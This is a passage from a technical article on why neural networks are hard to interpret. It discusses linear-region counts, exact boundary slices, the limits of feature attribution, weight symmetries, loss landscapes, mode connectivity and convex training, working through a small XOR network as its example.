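where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each layer except the last folds every input coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times, and the last layer cuts up the folded space. With two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this comes to 256 × 256 × 529, about 35 million regions. The same 96 neurons in one layer can make no more than 4,657. The only general ceiling that Montúfar and colleagues give is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, since each region needs its own pattern, and for 96 neurons that is about 8 × 10²⁸. For a single input, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017),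 in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found the exact maximum. If every layer has at least three neurons, it is the product of (nᵢ + 1) over the layers.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

These counts, often cited as evidence of how complicated deep networks are, assume weights chosen to produce as many regions as possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, took a network whose output zigzags 2ⁿ times with only 3n + 4 neurons, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the zigzags disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that the regions survive small enough changes to the weights, so such networks have some chance of arising at random, though it "may be very small". The elaborate networks therefore exist, but neither random starting weights nor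 training is likely to produce them.

The two researchers then bounded the average. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they proved that a network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights has on average at most

(T·N)^d / d!

regions per unit volume of input space, provided N is at least d. The depth of the network does not appear in the formula. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster, and the theorem requires limits on both. The reason is that a neuron adds many regions only if its weighted sum crosses zero again and again. That takes very steep slopes or closely coordinated ones, and random weights rarely supply either.

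Hanin and Rolnick expect a network with N neurons and d inputs to have roughly N^d/d! regions over the whole input space. With 96 neurons and two inputs, that is 4,608 regions, compared with the 35 million that the best weights can reach in three layers of 32. They trained networks of this shape to memorise random labels for random points, a task in which having many regions helps. The number of regions rose by only a small factor, and training failed when there were too many points to memorise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of regions in a flat slice through the inputs fell slightly at first, then recovered and stayed near its starting value.

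The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so for trained networks the evidence comes only from these experiments, which used small networks. The typical number of regions is also small only compared with the maximum. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's bound becomes 2^N, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons and MNIST images of 784 pixels, that is about 6 × 10⁵⁷ regions per unit volume. The results refute the idea that depth usually makes the division exponentially finer, but a list of the regions would still be too long to read.

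Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that no efficient algorithm can count the regions of a given network, even one with a single hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They also found six definitions of "linear region" in use. Their example network, with six hidden neurons, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. The definitions differ, for instance, on whether two neighbouring regions with the same formula count as one. Region counts from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

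### Regions that never meet the boundary

A region affects the classifier's answers only if the boundary runs through it. In the XOR network, the region where x1 + x2 ≤ 0 contains no boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, counted regions and boundary pieces separately. They trained networks of three sizes on three sets of points in the plane, each set harder to separate than the last. A straight line could separate the classes in the easiest set.

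| Parameters | Hidden layers | Regions, easiest set | Boundary pieces, easiest set | Regions, middle set | Boundary pieces, middle set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 3 | 36 | 1 | 121 | 10 |
| 517 | 6 | 80 | 2 | 166 | 8 |
| 1,743 | 9 | 167 | 2 | 622 | 6 |

On the middle set, the largest network had five times as many regions as the smallest but fewer boundary pieces. A boundary bends only where it crosses a line along which some neuron switches. In Snyder and Vishwanath's plots, most of the extra lines in the larger networks ran parallel to the boundary in layers and never crossed it, which may explain why the extra regions did not add boundary pieces. The XOR network has the same arrangement on a small scale. Snyder and Vishwanath could replace their largest network on the middle set with six linear classifiers, because the network outputs "true" exactly when at least one of the six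 does.

The pattern did not hold on the hardest set, where going from the smallest network to the largest raised the number of regions from 247 to 2,884 and the number of boundary pieces from 38 to 144. So the number of regions is a poor measure of how complicated a classifier is, but a larger network can still have a more complicated boundary. The evidence is also limited to inputs with two coordinates, because the method searches a grid of points to find the pieces. To apply it to digit images, Snyder and Vishwanath had to add a layer that reduced the 784 pixels to four to six numbers and search those instead.

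### Exact pictures of two-dimensional slices

SplineCam computes the boundary exactly, up to rounding errors, instead of sampling it on a grid. Its user picks a flat polygon in the input space, for example in the plane that passes through three images. Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in that plane. The program finds where these lines cross and traces the smaller polygons they enclose. Inside each smaller polygon, every second-layer neuron has a linear formula, so it also switches along a straight line. The program divides the polygons again along these lines and repeats this for every layer. The output neuron's lines in the final polygons together form the boundary.

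The method works on networks of realistic size. Humayun and colleagues found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds in a slice through a network with one hidden layer and 8 million parameters. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, they found about 1,000 regions in seven minutes, after replacing one type of operation with a simpler one. They also showed that a network with more parameters does not necessarily have more regions. In the same slice through MNIST, a network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, had 8,814 regions with 39,780 parameters.

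Because the boundary is exact, a user can look at images that lie on it. With clothing pictures, the images on the boundary between tops and trousers were ambiguous, with features of both. Some images on the boundary between the digits 2 and 3 looked clearly like a 3, so the network had probably put that part of its boundary in the wrong place. A user could notice this without understanding any weights.

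But a slice shows very little of the whole space. Every image in a plane through three photographs is a weighted mixture of those three, and the nearest point where the network's answer changes may lie in one of the thousands of directions that the plane leaves out. In one of Humayun and colleagues' slices, the boundary between two breeds of cat moved out of view between the 100th and 150th passes through the training data, though it still existed elsewhere in the space.

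The method is hard to extend to all directions because of the geometry of the regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that a region has on average at most 2d neighbours when there are d inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In a plane the limit is four, which matches the average of four corners per region that Humayun and colleagues measured. With 784 inputs it is 1,568, which a computer can handle. But a region can have far more corners than neighbours, as a cube in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi call the exact calculation intractable for most networks. Even a complete list of the boundary's pieces would be hard to use, since each piece would come with 784 coefficients and a description of where it ends.

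When a network has few inputs, mapping all of its linear regions is feasible and useful. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use such maps to prove that a controlled machine will return to rest after a disturbance. They train a ReLU network whose output should be zero at rest, positive everywhere else and never rising as the machine moves. Their program then lists every region and checks these conditions in each. The network is linear within a region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to show that it stays positive. In an example with two inputs and eight neurons, the program found 16 regions, ten of which violated a condition, and returned the violations for further training. They report that it lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. The program can certify a network that nobody has interpreted, as long as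 the property to be checked is precise and the network has few inputs.

### The boundaries of language models

Language models don't fit this picture. Most are transformers, whose attention heads each compute a weighted average of information from n words. The weight on word j is

exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(q·k₁) + … + exp(q·kₙ))

where q and the k's are lists of numbers that the model computes from the words. These weights change smoothly whenever the input does. Holding every neuron's gate fixed therefore no longer gives a linear formula, and the space doesn't divide into linear regions. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although these contain the kind of network they study as a building block.

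Language models also take a different kind of input: tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A photograph of a cat can change into one of a dog through a series of blends, but there is no text halfway between "cat" and "dog". Since the number of possible prompts is finite, there may be no prompt on which two answers tie exactly. In that case the boundary in the usual sense is empty, although the model still changes its answer from one prompt to the next.

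One way to plot a language model's decision boundary is to give it a task with numerical inputs. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, put labelled points from two classes into a prompt and asked for the class of new points. They queried a grid of points and plotted the answers, as for an ordinary classifier. The boundaries were often "irregularly non-smooth" even when the model was right on most test points, so high accuracy did not mean the model had learned a simple rule such as a straight line.

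Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, tried to extend the decision boundary to free text. They treat every possible output as a class and define the boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most likely outputs have equal probability. For a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters, they put the number of decision regions at about 10^169,790. This figure is the number of possible outputs of maximum length. It is an upper bound because an output has a region only if some prompt makes it the most likely one.

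Nobody can compare so many outputs, so Liang and colleagues measure how close a given prompt is to a tie:

Φ(x) = (ln P(y₁|x) − ln P(y₂|x))²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two most likely outputs for the prompt x. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, Φ is (ln 2)², about 0.48, and at a tie it is zero. To estimate Φ, the researchers sample a limited number of outputs from the model and compare the two most likely ones in the sample, and they prove limits on the resulting error. Φ measures how much more likely y₁ is than y₂, but it doesn't show which words a user would have to change to get y₂ instead. With the loan model, a reader could work out the equivalent change immediately from the boundary.

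Asking the model does not solve this either. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues had language models classify a case and then edit it just enough to change their own answer. The models usually changed the answer, but with far larger edits than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible edit, they typically changed too little to alter the answer.

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP as local readings

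Because whole boundaries are impractical to describe, most tools for explaining a single prediction describe the network near one input. These tools, called feature attribution methods, give each feature a score. The simplest is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exactly the list of coefficients a from the current region's formula, so it describes the network perfectly, but only within that region. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the region's edge from random points resembling MNIST images. With N neurons, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, so the range over which the gradient is guaranteed to be exact shrinks as networks grow. The gradient may stay roughly right beyond the edge if neighbouring regions have similar formulas, but the gradient alone doesn't show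 whether they do.

In the XOR network, the gradient at (0.45, 0.45) is (1, 1), so raising either input raises the output. At (0.55, 0.55) it is (−1, −1). Where x1 + x2 is negative, the gradient is (0, 0) and does not indicate that a boundary exists.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, samples a wider neighbourhood. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. The user chooses the neighbourhood's width, and this choice can change the result. Around (0.5, 0.5), the XOR network's output falls off equally on both sides. If the copies are spread evenly around that point, the best linear fit has coefficients of zero for both inputs, even though the output depends on both.

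SHAP, published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, scores each feature by its Shapley value, which is the effect of switching the feature from a baseline to its actual value, averaged over all orders of switching. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), switching x1 first raises f from 0 to 1, while switching it second lowers f from 1 to 0. The average is zero, and the same holds for x2. A model that always returned zero would get the same scores.

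In 2022 Tessa Han and colleagues showed that these three methods and five others all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the error. Han's team also proved that no single method can be best for every neighbourhood. Two of these methods can therefore disagree about a prediction without either being faulty, because they may be describing different parts of the same bent surface.

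### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a discouraging result about how much someone can infer about a model from such scores. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity, including SHAP and the related method integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

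With one feature, completeness fixes the score completely:

score = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Suppose the baseline is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the input is 0.5. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x both have the value 0.5 at this input and an average of 0.5 over the baseline, so both have a score of 0, even though one rises at the input and the other falls. The same problem arises with other scores, because we can give a model any slope near the input and then bend it elsewhere until its average produces the score we want. The argument extends to many features by linearity.

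Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a test between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature slightly will raise the output, or that it won't. The user sees only the scores. Any rule the user follows has a worst-case rate of correctly accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and a worst-case rate of correctly rejecting it when it is false. The theorem states that these two rates add up to at most 1. A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The result also covers questions about whether the model relies on a feature at all, and about what a rejected applicant could change to be accepted.

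The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with the necessary bends, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies mostly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because the difference in output between two very close inputs does reveal the slope between them. This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might work better on a network trained on real data, but Bilodeau and colleagues reported similar failures in experiments with trained networks. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME, because their scores are not complete.

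Their remedy is to state the question precisely and test the model on it directly. For example, running the model with x at 0.6 shows whether raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output. This works well for a specific question about a few features, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

Knowing more about the model can also resolve the ambiguity. In 2023, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg studied the link between Shapley values and additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score equals its function's value minus a constant, so plotting the scores for many inputs reveals the whole function. In the example above, the scores at 0.6 are 0.1 for the rising model and −0.1 for the falling one, so a second input is enough to tell them apart. Bordt and von Luxburg extended the scores to include combinations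 of features, which makes the same approach work for models with limited interactions. A deep network may have interactions among all its features, in which case there is a score for every combination.

Methods outside the theorem's scope also have limits. In 2025 Eric Günther and colleagues found that gradients do not narrow down the set of functions a model might be if it could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP scores do not if it could be any decision tree. The second result shows that the problem is not limited to neural networks, which matters when comparing them with readable models. A local explanation supports conclusions about other inputs only if the user has separate grounds for believing that the model is simple, such as a limit on how quickly its slopes can change. For a large network, someone would have to establish that limit first.

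## Non-convex training and interchangeable weights

A network's size and nonlinear decision boundary make it hard to interpret for someone who already has the weights. The other two standard reasons that networks are called hard to interpret, non-convex training and non-unique solutions, concern how training produced those weights. They are linked because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, which is enough to make the training problem non-convex.

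### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its function exactly as it was. The simplest one reorders the neurons in a hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

where wⱼ is the list of weights into neuron j, bⱼ is its bias, vⱼ is its output weight and c is the output bias. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neurons can trade places as long as each keeps its own weights and bias. That gives n! = n·(n − 1)·…·1 orderings. The XOR network has two:

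h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), f = h1 − 2·h2

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), f = −2·h1 + h2

A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has (100!)³ orderings, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷³.

Another symmetry comes from the shape of ReLU. For any positive number k, ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z). We can therefore multiply everything that goes into a neuron by k and divide what comes out by k:

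(v/k)·ReLU(k·w·x + k·b) = v·ReLU(w·x + b)

In the XOR network, h2 could be replaced with ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10) and given an output weight of −0.2 without changing the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts this redundancy and notes that every hidden neuron has its own scale factor. Networks that use the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU have a sign symmetry instead, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

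These symmetries resemble the choice of variable names in a computer program. Renaming the variables changes the text but doesn't make the program harder to understand. However, the symmetries make the size of a single weight a poor measure of its importance. Deleting the output weight of −0.2 changes the function exactly as much as deleting the −2 in the original network. Song Han's pruning method deletes the smallest weights, so it could remove different connections from two networks that compute the same function.

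A reader can avoid this problem by rescaling every neuron to a common standard before comparing weights. Training often does part of this rescaling through weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For each neuron, the penalty is lowest when the squares of its incoming weights have the same sum as the squares of its outgoing weights, and this fixes k. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) note in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* that a ReLU network without such a penalty always has infinitely many optimal settings. Weight decay does not reduce the n! possible orderings, because they all have the same penalty.

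### Rotations and matrix products in transformers

Transformers have larger symmetries. An attention head compares two words by multiplying their activations, x and x′, by tables of weights W_Q and W_K, and taking the product of the results:

score = (x·W_Q)·(x′·W_K)ᵀ = x·(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)·x′ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Only the combined table W_Q·W_Kᵀ affects the score. We can multiply W_Q by any invertible table M, and as long as we multiply W_K by the transposed inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The head uses another pair of tables to decide what information to pass on, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, derive the same freedom for that pair. In a typical model with 12 heads and 768 activations per word, each head has 196,608 weights, and M and its counterpart provide 8,192 directions in which someone could change them without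 any effect on the function. This is about 4% of the total.

Many recent models have less of this freedom. They encode word order by rotating x·W_Q and x′·W_K through angles that depend on the words' positions. These rotations come between W_Q and W_K, so most choices of M no longer cancel. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which ones still do. For a head whose queries are lists of 64 numbers, the freedom in W_Q and W_K falls from 64² = 4,096 dimensions to 64. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, two attention layers of this kind that compute the same function differ only by these changes and by the order of their heads.

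Another symmetry involves the whole model. Each word has a running list of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer divides the list by its overall size before reading it. Rotating the list changes its entries but not its size, so we can rotate the entire stream and adjust every table that reads or writes it so that the model's output stays the same. Li and Shen (2026) write out the adjustment in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Models that use LayerNorm, the other common normalisation step, first need an exact conversion to this form.

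A single entry of W_Q therefore has no meaning of its own, and the architecture doesn't give the 17th number in the residual stream a meaning either. It is better to study the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Engineers who merge models have reached the same conclusion. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that combines these products directly instead of the individual weight matrices.

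### When the function fixes the weights

If these symmetries were the only way to change the weights without changing the function, anyone who knew the function could in principle work out the weights, apart from their order and scale. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign changes.

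ReLU networks are more complicated, but the geometry of their linear regions helps reveal their weights. A second-layer neuron's switching line bends where it crosses a first-layer neuron's, so someone who can query the network can trace the bends and work out which neuron feeds which. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this into a method for recovering the weights, up to the order and scaling of the neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) gives the conditions for this recovery. Each pair of neurons in adjacent layers must have switching lines that cross, and the network's formula must change at the bends the method relies on.

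Other researchers have asked which architectures have any identifiable settings. In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed that they exist for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues showed the same for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. In these architectures, the function can therefore vary in as many independent ways as there are parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron's scale. For the XOR network, that is seven out of nine. For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, it is 98,501 out of 98,801, so rescaling accounts for only 300 of the parameters.

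The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures. Their theorem guarantees a region of identifiable settings in each one, but the region may be small. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such settings are by drawing 5,000 sets of random weights for each of several architectures, with as many inputs as neurons per layer:

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
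| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are the shares of networks with no sign of extra freedom. These networks were narrow and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large trained model, but they show that the extra freedom is common.

Some of it is easy to explain. A second-layer neuron with only negative weights and a negative bias never switches on, because the activations it reads are never negative, so small changes to those weights do nothing. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together, the weight between them has no effect. In both cases the network has a useless part that a reader could ignore. Grillo and Montúfar proved that freedom can also remain when no neuron is removable. A simple identity shows how two networks of the same size can differ by more than order and scale:

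ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Both sides compute a ramp that is 0 for negative x, rises with x from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The first neuron on the left is on when x is positive, while the first neuron on the right is on when x is negative. A reader would describe these two neurons quite differently, but no experiment on the function alone could show which description applies.

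The XOR network has no such alternative. Its function bends where x1 + x2 equals 0 and 1, and is zero wherever x1 + x2 is negative. With two hidden neurons, only the textbook pair produces this function, apart from reordering or rescaling the neurons. But this argument requires the function to match on the whole plane, and training on XOR supplies only four points.

### Averaging two copies of the XOR network

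The swap of the two XOR neurons is enough to prove that the training problem is non-convex. Take the two orderings above and average them, parameter by parameter. Both neurons then have input weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5, and both output weights are (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The average network therefore computes

f = −ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

The network returns 0 on (0, 0), which is correct. It returns −0.5 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it should return 1, and −1.5 on (1, 1), where it should return 0. The squared errors are 0, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.25, with a mean of 1.6875. With the threshold at 0.5, the network classifies every input as 0 and gets two of the four wrong.

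Both of the original settings have zero error. If the error were a convex function of the weights, the error halfway between them could not exceed the average of the two, which is also zero. The averaged network's error is higher than that, so the function isn't convex. The averaged network also does much worse than a network that ignores its inputs and always returns 0.5, which would have a mean squared error of 0.25.

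The argument extends to hidden layers of any size. If the error were convex, averaging the weights over all n! orderings of a layer's n neurons would give an error no higher than the original. But averaging makes all n neurons identical, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron. The training problem is therefore non-convex whenever a layer of different neurons does better than one neuron can, which is why layers have several.

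### Local minima and saddle points

The smallest example of a non-convex landscape has two weights and no ReLU. Let f = w₂·w₁·x, with one training example, x = 1, whose correct answer is 1. The error is

R = (1 − w₁·w₂)²

The error is zero wherever w₁·w₂ = 1, on two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The point (0, 0) is halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the slope there is zero in every direction. From that point, the error falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. This makes (0, 0) a saddle point, in this case created by the symmetry.

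The XOR network also has a local minimum with an error above zero. Suppose both hidden biases are −5 and the output bias is 0.5. Neither hidden neuron is on for any of the four inputs, so the network always returns 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. Small changes to the hidden neurons leave them off, and changing the output bias raises the error. Gradient descent would therefore stay at this point.

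Training can also get stuck when the neurons are working. To study this, researchers use a "teacher" network to label the data and train a "student" of the same form to copy it, so they know a perfect solution exists. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved, partly by computer, that ReLU students can have local minima with an error above zero. Adding neurons to the student does not always remove these minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) describes a teacher with three neurons for which such a minimum exists however many neurons the student has.

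But a minimum may exist without training finding it. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied the same kind of student with many inputs and found that extra neurons make the perfect solutions easier to reach, so fewer runs end at a bad minimum. Both results are compatible with practitioners' experience that large networks usually train well.

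### Low-error paths between solutions

On the straight line between the two XOR orderings, the mean squared error a fraction t of the way along is

27·t²·(1 − t)²

The error rises from zero to 1.6875 at the midpoint and falls back to zero. The loss barrier is the height of such a hump above the line joining the errors at the two ends. In 2018 two teams, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found that curved paths of almost constant error join networks from separate training runs, a phenomenon now known as mode connectivity. Two solutions can therefore be connected even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

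A spare neuron shows how such a path can exist. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron to the XOR network, with an output weight of zero, and use it to swap the first two. The third neuron has no effect on the output, so we can gradually change its input weights and bias to match those of the first. The two neurons are now identical, so we can shift the output weight from the first to the third without changing f, as long as the total stays at 1. The first neuron is now the spare. In the same way, we copy the second neuron's input weights and bias to the first and shift its output weight there, then do the same from the third to the second. The first two neurons have now swapped places, and f has stayed the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues report a general theorem of this kind by Berfin Şimşek and colleagues, that one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies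 of a minimal tanh network.

Kim and colleagues traced how the set of optimal settings changes as neurons are added to a network with one hidden layer, one output and weight decay. At the smallest width that reaches the best possible value, the optimal settings are a finite number of isolated points. With more neurons, some of these points grow into connected sets, then no isolated points remain, and eventually all the optimal settings form one connected set. That single set has formed by the time there is one more neuron than training examples, which means five neurons for XOR.

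### Matching neurons before averaging

If reordering neurons causes the barrier, undoing the reordering should remove it. This is trivially true for the two XOR settings, because putting the neurons in the same order makes the networks identical. Separately trained networks aren't exact copies of each other, but in 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the barrier between them also comes from neuron order.

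In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested the idea on larger networks. They reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another as closely as possible and then averaged the two. The barrier disappeared for two ResNet image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They argued that once neuron order is taken into account, the solutions often lie in what is nearly a single basin of low error, but also gave a counterexample.

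Reordering neurons was not enough for transformers, as their larger symmetries would suggest. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added rotations of the residual stream. They first matched two models by comparing weights, then used gradient descent to adjust the match so that the error of the models in between became as low as possible. Li and Shen included the freedom inside the attention heads as well, and transformed both models instead of only one. The table gives the loss barriers that each team reported:

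| Models | Raw weights | Matched by weights alone | Match adjusted by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion parameters (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

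The language models' loss is logarithmic, so a barrier of 4.60 means that the model at the worst point on the path typically gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models did. With a barrier of 0.23, the probability is about a fifth lower than in the original models.

Tran and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They found a low-error straight path between fully retrained transformers on small datasets, but not on any of their large ones, including ImageNet and WikiText-103. The two results may be compatible, because Tran and colleagues matched their models by weights alone and did not rotate the residual stream. Matching by weights alone also achieved almost nothing for the Pythia models in Li and Shen's experiments. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify that a given match is the best one, so a failed search doesn't prove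 that no good match exists. Factors other than size also matter, since Li and Shen report a low barrier for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but a much higher one for the similarly large OLMo-7B.

A low barrier after matching suggests that the networks from two runs divide the computation in corresponding ways, so an explanation of one has some chance of applying to the other. This evidence is indirect, because the alignment in the last column was trained to make the error low, and two networks can have equally low error while computing different functions.

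### Trees that are hard to find and easy to read

None of this shows that a model from a non-convex training problem must be unreadable. The XOR network is a counterexample.

Decision trees are an example outside neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A tree for XOR tests whether x1 is 1. If it is not, the tree outputs x2, and if it is, the tree outputs the opposite of x2. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest showed in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, meaning no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) mentions this result while recommending trees for tasks that need interpretable rules. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) quotes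 the statistician Leo Breiman's statement that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability, then explains how hard optimal trees are to find.

Most software builds decision trees greedily, choosing the question that helps most at each step. This approach fails on XOR in much the same way as gradient descent slows at a saddle point. Asking about x1 alone leaves one 0 and one 1 on each branch, and the same is true of x2, so neither appears to help until the second question is asked. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that a program needs to search thoroughly only near the top of a tree and can be greedy further down, which makes the search orders of magnitude faster with little loss of quality. The faster search doesn't change how a person reads the finished tree.

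### Convex training of ReLU networks

The reverse test is to train a ReLU network by solving a convex problem and see whether the result becomes readable. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* how to train networks with one hidden layer and weight decay this way.

Their method relies on the fact that the training set is finite. A neuron is on for some of the n training examples and off for the others, and only a limited number of these on/off patterns are possible. Once we fix a neuron's pattern, its output on the training examples is linear in its weights. So instead of letting each neuron find its own pattern, the method lists all P possible patterns and gives each one two lists of weights, vᵢ for a neuron that adds to the output and uᵢ for one that subtracts from it. It then minimises

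½·‖Σᵢ Dᵢ·X·(vᵢ − uᵢ) − y‖² + β·Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖uᵢ‖)

Here X is the table of training inputs, y is the list of correct answers, and Dᵢ keeps the examples for which pattern i is on and replaces the others with zero. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, and β sets the strength of the weight decay. The constraints require each vᵢ and uᵢ to produce pattern i. This problem is convex, and its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network has enough neurons. Having as many neurons as training examples is always enough. Each non-zero vᵢ or uᵢ then converts directly into a neuron.

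For XOR, with a bias for each neuron, there are 14 patterns. They are all the true/false functions of two inputs except XOR and its opposite, the two that a single weighted sum cannot compute. With three numbers in each list, the convex problem has 2 × 3 × 14 = 84 unknowns, compared with nine parameters in the original network. As β approaches zero, its solution is

f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

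This network differs from the textbook one, and the penalty favors it because its weights are smaller. The penalty multiplies the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector by the size of its output weight, then adds up the results. The total is about 2.8 for this network and 4.9 for the textbook one.

The solution is easy to read because it has two neurons. A convex solution with 5,000 neurons would still be a sum of 5,000 ReLUs, with overlapping contributions and linear regions like those of any other network that size. Convexity guarantees that the solver finds the best setting, but that setting is also a global minimum of the original non-convex problem, so gradient descent might have found it too.

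Pilanci and Ergen point out that the program can have several optimal solutions, for example when two neurons with proportional weights could be merged into one. Kim and colleagues describe the full set of optima as a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. With squared error, every solution in the polytope gives the same predictions on the training data.

The method also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For 60,000 training images with 784 independent pixel values, Pilanci and Ergen's formula gives an upper bound of about 10^1,820 patterns. They suggest sampling some of the patterns, which worked well in their experiments but removes the guarantee. The method in this form applies to networks with one hidden layer. Researchers have extended it to some other designs, but ordinary deep networks still depend on gradient descent.

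### What the starting weights decide

Non-convexity explains why the training objective alone doesn't determine a network's weights. By contrast, when logistic regression has a unique minimum, an analyst can explain a coefficient of 0.8 for missed payments by saying that no other value fits the data as well.

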